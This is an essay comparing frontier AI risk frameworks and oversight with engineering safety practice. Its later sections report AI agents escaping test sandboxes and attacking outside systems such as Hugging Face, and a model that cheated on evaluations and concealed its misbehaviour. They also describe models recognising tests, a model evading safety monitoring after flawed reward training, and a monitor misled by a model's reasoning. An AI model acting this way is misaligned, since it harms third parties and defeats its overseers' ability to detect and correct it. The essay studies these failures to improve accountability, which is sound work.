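Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues think a framework should state the tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, then link levels of risk to levels of protection. For example, a company could promise that if a model answers more than 60% of a set of questions on making viruses, its filters will block at least 99.9% of such requests. It would also explain why this keeps the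 risk within its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, as the building committees did when they chose a permitted stress.

The frameworks also left room for discretion. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a release. Several measured risk relative to competitors' models, which could let standards slip across the industry. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

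Stelling and colleagues all worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and one of them, Siméon Campos, had co-written the benchmark they used. They scored companies on their written commitments, so a careless company with a good document would score higher than a careful one with a vague document. The scores are also out of date for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy. But the finding about risk tolerance does not depend much on the scoring, because anyone can check whether a framework states a probability.

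A capability threshold also differs from a limit on harm. The US nuclear regulator's safety goal works out to about 5 prompt deaths a year per 10 million people living near a reactor. An AI threshold describes what a model can do, but the model's effect on people depends on much else, including how many people use it. Suppose a model could help one in every million users carry out a serious attack. It would be at the same threshold whether a company gave it to 1,000 vetted customers or to 100 million people, but the expected number of attacks would be about 0.001 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

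*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that risk management normally begins by defining the criteria for acceptable risk and the product's intended use and limits. It also finds that some emerging safety practices fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. Existing AI standards mostly deal with systems built for a narrow purpose. A frontier model has so many uses that its developer cannot list them all, and its abilities depend on the instructions and tools that people give it. This makes a numerical limit harder to set for AI than for a reactor. A company could still publish a rough estimate of harm with a wide range, which would show outsiders how much risk it thought it was accepting.

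### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union comes closest to regulating this decision. Its Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each large-scale risk, the developer has to define measurable tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It also has to explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards.

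The Code does not specify the size of this margin. Suppose a developer places a dangerous tier at a score of 60% on some test and treats any model that scores above 50% as having reached it. This 10-point margin is adequate if scores rise by 5 points between tests. If they can jump from 45% to 65%, the developer may not notice the danger until the model is already past the tier. An AI developer has to guess how much better its next model will be, whereas a boiler designer's safety factor covers variation in steel that engineers have measured for more than a century.

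Three US agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escape their operators' controls during training or testing. According to a lawyer's summary in the National Law Review, an organisation should assess the risks beforehand and start or resume work "only when leadership is satisfied with the risk." One assessment can cover many training runs. After an incident, the organisation should document its decision to restart and the remaining risk it has accepted. According to ExecutiveGov, a task group of a consortium run by NIST, one of the three agencies, gave feedback on the practices.

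A cautious leader and a reckless one could both be satisfied, and so both comply. The written record may matter more, because it would show a court or an inquiry what the leaders knew when they accepted the risk. The summary in the National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If so, judges may have to decide, as in the case of the tugs without radios, whether a whole industry's custom is good enough.

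California law is binding, but it relies on the companies' own promises. It requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague promise is hard to break. In November 2026 an expert group advising the governor recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

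Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, announced a plan in October to develop shared best practice with developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements, although the results could later inform formal technical standards. Engineering codes often began this way, with practitioners agreeing on good practice before any legislature made it compulsory.

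Five weeks later, a committee of MPs argued that best practice was not enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds as the first of ten gaps in British policy. The MPs concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risks society should accept.

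OpenAI's leaders argue that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, although their proposal doesn't say how anyone would enforce a limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to be able to block a model, including its training or internal use, if they consider the risks unacceptable. Until a government takes on such a power, the companies will keep deciding whether their models are safe enough.

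### Compared with a code committee

Most AI frameworks give neither a probability of harm nor a number that an outsider could check. The boiler code also gives no probability of harm, but an inspector can measure a plate and calculate whether a boiler complies.

The decision-makers also differ. Manufacturers on a balanced code committee need votes from other groups to pass a rule, whereas OpenAI's advisory group consists of employees, and the chief executive can overrule it. OpenAI's competitors and the people whom a mistake could harm have no vote. The OpenAI board's committee is the nearest equivalent to the ASME board that approves the boiler committee's decisions, but it oversees one company's product instead of a rule for an industry.

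Independent people are beginning to take part. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its models and internal systems. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access was much narrower than the company had promised. None of the four organisations appears to have a vote on whether a model is released.

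A frontier developer's system card contains far more reasoning than a code committee usually publishes, and it is free to read. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, though Claude is Anthropic's own product and so not an independent reviewer. But a code committee publishes its draft and answers objections before the rule takes effect, whereas a system card usually comes out with the model, too late for a reader who finds a mistake to influence the decision to release it.

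The developers also have much more money at stake than most committee members. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, and earlier reports suggested that it might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*. At that value, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company would have $20 million of stock. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing not to give in to commercial pressure. California had sued OpenAI that month, alleging that its culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though the allegation does not show that OpenAI's decisions were wrong.

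Shareholders would lose heavily if a model caused a disaster, so their financial stake also gives them a reason to want caution. Anthropic warned investors that breaking its safety commitments could cause a crisis with its employees and the public. But a similar reason for caution did not prevent the failures at Boeing.

Speed is one advantage a company's staff have over a committee. In 2014 ASME's board took about 11 weeks to approve a batch of code cases after the committee had considered them. Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months. A company can tighten a threshold that turns out to be too lax before its next model is ready, but it can loosen one just as quickly, without first having to persuade an insurer or a customer.

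## Does frontier AI have the experience that engineering judgment requires?

A company that can change a safety threshold within weeks still needs some reason to think the new threshold is better. Boiler committees get most of their reasons from experience, but experience teaches people something only under certain conditions. Kahneman and Klein named stable regularities and practice with feedback, and the engineering cases suggest a longer list. People who set safety levels by judgment need:

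- many comparable cases
- feedback that arrives soon and is easy to interpret
- a product that changes slowly enough for its lessons to stay true
- some understanding of what causes failures
- a record of failures that the whole field can read
- practitioners who answer for their work

### Billions of uses

Frontier AI provides far more cases than boilers. In July 2025 OpenAI said that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message is an independent trial, the same formula applies as for reactor-years. With 95% confidence, n trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3/n. Supporting a rate of 1 in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, and ChatGPT's users send that many messages in under two minutes.

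The trials also have to resemble the situation people are worried about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap in filtering lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Even if none of those chats led to any harm, the formula's answer of 1 in 44 million would mean little for a public release, because contractors are not a fair sample of the people who might want a weapon. Rare conditions cause a similar problem. If a model misbehaves only in circumstances that arise once in 10 million messages, there is a 74% chance that those circumstances never arise in three million messages.

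In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini calculated how little failure-free running can show. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for T hours without failing has a T / (T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 1/2. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see a billion, which would take one program about 114,000 years. AI developers have an advantage because a million copies of a model would together run for a billion hours in about six weeks, but this works only if the copies do representative work and the model stays the same.

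Fixing common failures may also do little to prevent rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system. The system had to run about 12 times as long for the average time between failures to become 3.6 times as long. Frequent faults appear early, so testers remove them first. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

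Small failures can also have different causes from catastrophic ones. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers after a tower was overfilled with flammable liquid. A review panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. But preventing injuries such as slips and falls did not prevent the tower from being overfilled. A falling rate of wrong answers may be equally poor evidence about whether a model would sabotage a computer network.

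### Tests that the product can recognise

A steel plate breaks in a testing machine much as it would in a boiler. Tests predict the behaviour of products that contain software less reliably. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People at Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

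There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computer system for testing) had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), prepared by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists awareness of tests among the behaviours that now make safety testing difficult. This evidence doesn't establish how often models recognise tests, or how much recognising them changes what the models do.

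Cheating also makes results hard to interpret. METR (2026), the non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tried with the same set-up. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, from OpenAI's other test scores and the general trend, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. That seems reasonable, but METR had to use judgment because its measurement had failed.

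METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's faults, which included concealing misbehaviour. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. If a well-behaved model and a deceptive one would each pass a test 99% of the time, a pass does not help the developer tell which one it has. When welds stop failing inspection, an engineer can normally take that as evidence that the welds have improved, because welds cannot learn to avoid detection.

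### A different model every few months

Even clear feedback about one model may not apply to the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then replaced it with Opus 4.8 by May and Opus 5 by July. Littlewood and Strigini explain that past success is evidence about a new product only if that product closely resembles the earlier ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

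They also give a formula for a developer's record. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and an observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. A developer could fairly say that it knows much more than this about its next model, but its confidence then depends mostly on that knowledge, not on the ten earlier models.

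Retraining a model to remove a fault has the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program could become. The developer can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time.

AISI's experience in July 2026 shows how much models can differ. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had 44 runs and no such actions. If AISI had tested only those five, the 3/n formula would have put the rate below about 7%, a third of the rate for Mythos 5. The comparison is rough because some runs had faulty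 instructions and the runs were not fully independent, since one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

Engineers usually allow for surprises in a new version by making it stronger than necessary. This works because a structure responds fairly smoothly to load, so a floor that holds 200 pounds per square foot will also hold 100. Littlewood and Strigini note that software normally lacks this smoothness and a clear measure of stress. For example, a model that refuses a thousand aggressive requests for help with an attack may still answer a polite one in an unusual format.

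### The failures of 2026

AISI's incident was one of several that became known that summer. All happened during tests of hacking ability, in which testers had reduced or switched off some of the models' usual safeguards. The table draws on AISI's report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Nolan (2026), who reported the pauses in training.

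| Organisation | What it had relied on | What happened | What it changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Controls that kept test systems off the internet | Models broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company | Paused some training for two weeks and expanded monitoring |
| Anthropic | Mainly the correct set-up of each test environment | Models gained access to other organisations' systems in four separate incidents | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks, and added live blocking and checks on isolation |
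| AISI | A judgment that earlier models could safely have internet access | Agents acted against real people and organisations | Now requires a reason for internet access, and is adding live monitoring |

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its incident, partly because a volunteer refused to approve an agent's malicious code. AISI says it had considered the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge made a similar mistake when they kept an assumption about wind that had suited heavier decks. But AI models changed over months rather than over decades, as suspension bridges had.

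The feedback was slow for such a fast-moving technology. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their sandbox, and that an alert in June did not stop the tests. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until it asked the company to cancel some login credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, notes that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, and in August it found a fourth that had gone unnoticed since January.

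Investigators only partly understand the causes. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. After more analysis, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased towards finishing the task and that the company had relied on it too heavily. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

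Anthropic came closer to an engineer's test of a suspected cause when it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring more than Anthropic's ordinary models did. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Flawed rewards are therefore a plausible cause, but Anthropic found no single root cause for its own incidents. When Anthropic repeated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

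The field has at least a record of failures. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then used details from OpenAI's report to test its own models. The public AI Incident Database covers AISI's case in *Incident 1633*. But much of this record depends on what companies choose to share. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the warning signs went back to May. Anthropic has given METR wider access for a review of its incidents, including interviews with staff. In civil aviation, by contrast, government investigators decide how far back to look.

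### Is AI development a profession?

Michael Davis defined judgment as a disposition to act as competent members of a discipline act. It is unclear whether AI development is a discipline in that sense. Its practitioners have demanding training, conferences and shared methods. But they are not licensed, and no body can bar a careless developer from working on the next model.

In 1999 the Association for Computing Machinery, software engineers' largest American society, opposed licensing them, arguing that knowledge in the field was too immature and that a licence would give the public false assurance. A licensing exam began in the United States in 2013, but the organisers dropped it after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings.

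Licences are not essential, however. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so many designers of cars and aircraft have no licence. Their employers answer to regulators and courts instead. AI companies face lawsuits too, and California can fine large developers that break its AI safety law. But courts have no long-established standard of practice for judging whether an AI developer was careless. Outside testers don't fill this gap. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says OpenAI did not change the conclusions, but warns the public not to treat such a test as formal oversight.

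### What experts can foresee

People without experience of a danger can still try to forecast it, but AI experts have predicted advances both much too early and much too late. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. By contrast, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, the median forecast was that a machine would write a good high-school history essay in about 2026, but chatbots could do this by 2023.

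Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, who on the whole gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The corresponding date for fully automating every occupation was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Trends in test scores may be a better guide, but AISI reported in May 2026 that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends for hacking ability.

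Experts disagree even more about catastrophe. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave about a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and more than a third gave at least 10%. In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. This resembles the disagreement over reactor accidents in 1957. Engineers eventually learned more from operating reactors and from accidents that containment kept small, but nobody would survive some of the possible AI catastrophes to learn from them.

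### Is AI a normal technology?

Some researchers think this is too pessimistic because developers can build experience by releasing models gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* supports a version of this view. It points out that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside Anthropic, after the initial checks, and argues for staged deployment with live monitoring. Like Peck's observational method, gradual release works only if people can still act after the warning. It also cannot prevent failures like those of 2026, which happened in tests rather than in products on sale.

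In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also expect people not to give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, which should expose most dangerous systems early. Engineers normally gain experience this way. But this depends on a system behaving the same way when the stakes rise, and tests are weak evidence of that if the model can recognise them as tests. People can also give a system more access than they intended, as happened in Anthropic's incidents.

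A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. Its authors say they have no expertise in AI, but they have long studied exaggerated fears of other technologies. They attribute the Hugging Face attack to rewarded cheating, impossible tasks, disabled safeguards and a poorly secured sandbox. They compare such tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits, and they see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

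The evidence supports much of this. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that models had goals beyond the assigned task. But impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour. AISI's agents sometimes acted without authorisation even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. The aircraft comparison is also too generous, because these tests reached people who had not agreed to take part, while a test pilot flies over empty desert.

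Security specialists have perhaps the best claim to relevant experience. Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor*, written by someone with nearly 30 years in technology, argues that established practices such as limiting each system's access also apply to AI agents. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet, and the Singapore Consensus says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Still, Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake, a kind of failure that traditional security alarms don't have.

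Critics of all these views reply that none of this experience covers loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. No such catastrophe has happened, and a system able to cause one would differ from every model that people have managed safely. This is a strong objection to claims that the risk is known to be small, but it is not evidence that the risk is large, since there would also be no cases if the danger did not exist.

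### From wrong answers to loss of control

Developers have much of the experience they need to judge everyday errors, such as a wrong date or an invented court case, because these errors are common, users can often spot them, and developers can put the same questions to each new model. Some harms to users are harder to learn from. If talking to a chatbot every day worsens someone's depression, the effect may take months to show, and the chatbot may be only one of several possible causes.

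Cyberattacks and escapes from test systems are an intermediate case. Developers can draw on decades of security engineering, and the incidents of 2026 added detailed evidence. But they lack a good basis for trusting a safeguard against the next, more capable model. Guidance for British nuclear plants addressed a similar doubt about software. It did not allow designers to assume that software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so they needed separate protection for the cases in which it failed.

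Developers have much less experience to draw on for biological weapons. Biologists know which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and testers can measure how often a filter blocks a dangerous request. But serious attackers are rare and secretive, so developers may get no feedback until an attack happens. The Singapore Consensus reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with these abilities. These results show that a danger may exist, but there are too few cases to tell how much AI help changes the chance of an attack.

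Developers have almost no direct experience of loss of control. Their best evidence against it is that current models lack certain abilities, which testers can at least partly measure. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. This kind of evidence gets weaker as models improve and as tests like METR's become harder to interpret. Once a model has the abilities, its developer has to argue that it would not misuse them, but Anthropic acknowledges that building tests that show how a model will behave in real use is an open research problem. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Nobody has a set of past cases for checking either rating.

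## What makes professional judgment more reliable and accountable?

When there are no past cases to check a judgment against, outsiders can still examine the reasoning behind it and ask whether any insiders disagreed. Engineers have several safeguards that help with this, each for a different fault. Independent reviewers look for mistakes that the designers missed, and licensing keeps out incompetent people. Confidential reporting collects near-misses that no single organisation would see often enough to learn from. Protection for dissenters lets warnings get past managers who would rather not hear them, and a safety case requires people to write down why they think a system is safe. Most of these safeguards help people estimate a risk, but few settle who may accept it on behalf of others.

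### Checkers and licences

In their Zurich research on construction failures, Matousek and Schneider estimated that a careful reading by the next person in the process would have caught about a third of the errors, and extra checks roughly another half. They already knew what had gone wrong in each case, so real checkers would probably do worse.

Adding checkers helps less if they all trained the same way. Suppose one design in 100 contains a serious error and a checker catches 80% of them, which leaves errors in 1 design in 500. A second, fully independent checker would reduce that to 1 in 2,500. But if half the errors the first checker misses are ones that anyone with the same training would miss, adding similar checkers cannot reduce the rate below 1 in 1,000.

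Who chooses the checker also matters. In Germany the building authority has traditionally appointed the engineer who checks a large building's structural calculations. The companies that sold the cladding for Grenfell Tower, by contrast, were customers of the bodies that tested and certified it.

Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 people, most of them children. A licence sets a minimum standard, and the fear of losing it gives an engineer a reason to refuse a client. After two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers. But the evidence that licensing improves quality is weak. A 2015 White House review found that only 2 of 12 studies linked stricter licensing to better quality, though most of the studies covered occupations very different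 from engineering, such as dentistry.

### Near-misses and disagreements

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake about six weeks earlier and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA soon set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, and analysts remove the names before adding it to a public database. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it normally does not fine or suspend someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

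Pooling reports matters most for rare mistakes. Suppose a misleading chart causes a crew to make a mistake once in every 50,000 approaches, and one such mistake in 100 ends in a crash. An airline that flies the approach 5,000 times a year can expect the mistake about once a decade. Twenty such airlines together can expect it about twice a year, but a crash only about once in 50 years. If even half the crews report the mistake, NASA can warn everyone long before a crash is likely.

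NASA has received more than two million reports, but it warns against using them to measure how often something happens. If reports about a runway sign double, the sign may be causing more trouble, or pilots may be reporting it more because they heard others complain. The same uncertainty makes it hard to say how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a formal procedure for employees who think it has made the wrong decision about safety. The employee files a differing professional opinion, and a small panel examines it. The panel includes someone from a list the employee supplies. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. The NRC forbids retaliation and can publish the record if the employee agrees.

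Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant at up to about 0.7 g. The plant's licence included an earthquake standard of 0.4 g with cautious assumptions, and the NRC had also accepted a separate analysis for 0.75 g with less cautious ones. Peck argued that the plant had to meet the 0.4 g standard and should not run until it did. The NRC decided in 2014 that the 0.75 g analysis was enough.

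The two sides mostly agreed about how hard the ground could shake but disagreed about which margin the plant needed. The procedure left that decision with the agency Peck was criticising, though it put his reasons on record for outsiders to read. Because the procedure is slow, a similar one could hardly have helped the engineers who had one evening to argue against launching *Challenger*, but it might have helped the previous summer, when Roger Boisjoly wrote his memo.

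### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. No British platform has since had a disaster on that scale, but a new regulator and better emergency valves arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much the safety cases contributed.

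A very short safety case for a refinery tower that could overflow with flammable liquid might look like this:

- **Claim:** the tower will overflow less than once in 10,000 years.
- **Argument:** the level rises too high about once a year. An overflow then requires the operator to miss the rise and the automatic shut-off to fail.
- **Evidence:** operators missed 1 in 20 such rises in a simulator, and the shut-off failed once in 1,000 tests. This gives 1/20 × 1/1,000, or one overflow in 20,000 years.
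- **Assumptions:** the operator's gauge and the shut-off use separate sensors, and operators do as well on a night shift as in the simulator.

Because all this is in writing, a critic can challenge any part of it. One failure in 1,000 tests is consistent with a true failure rate almost five times the observed one, which would mean an overflow about every 4,200 years and defeat the claim. If an electrician later connects the gauge and the shut-off to one sensor, the argument fails even though the test results are still correct. Someone who lives beside the refinery could accept every figure but still think that once in 10,000 years is too often.

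### The Nimrod

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so the task became a paper exercise. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it did not make clear to the ministry that more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent reviewer, supported signing off the work without checking it properly.

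Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite this kind of mistake because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She prefers hazard analysis, in which engineers assume that an accident can happen and work out how. With the refinery tower, someone defending the claim might count successful tests of the shut-off, while someone working out how the tower could overflow would ask which parts the shut-off shares with the gauge. Leveson also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

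Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", making them short, and having the people who operate the equipment write them. The ministry kept the old name. To build criticism into the method, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want authors to record "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might be wrong, along with the answer to each. This probably helps careful authors, but those who only want approval can choose objections that are easy to answer, so someone else needs to supply some of the objections.

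### Safety cases for training AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for preparing safety cases before reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover a model's later use, inside or outside the company. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

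Some of the guidelines address the faults that Leveson and Haddon-Cave found. They provide for dissent through pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. They also call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, should each be able to veto a training run. Managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

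By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, and said its new requirements were slowing model releases. This suggests that the guidelines are now partly in use, though they are still the company's own policy. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the method relies on listing risks, so it does not help with a risk nobody has thought of.

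### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has come closer to keeping this promise. In October it gave six people from METR office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level of access, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish.

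Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the independent evaluators working inside the company to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for a regulator that can order the bank to change.

The table shows the terms OpenAI agreed with its four outside assessors. It is based on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on ITPro.

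| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
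| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They cannot read the company's internal messages, and if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says that such work has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

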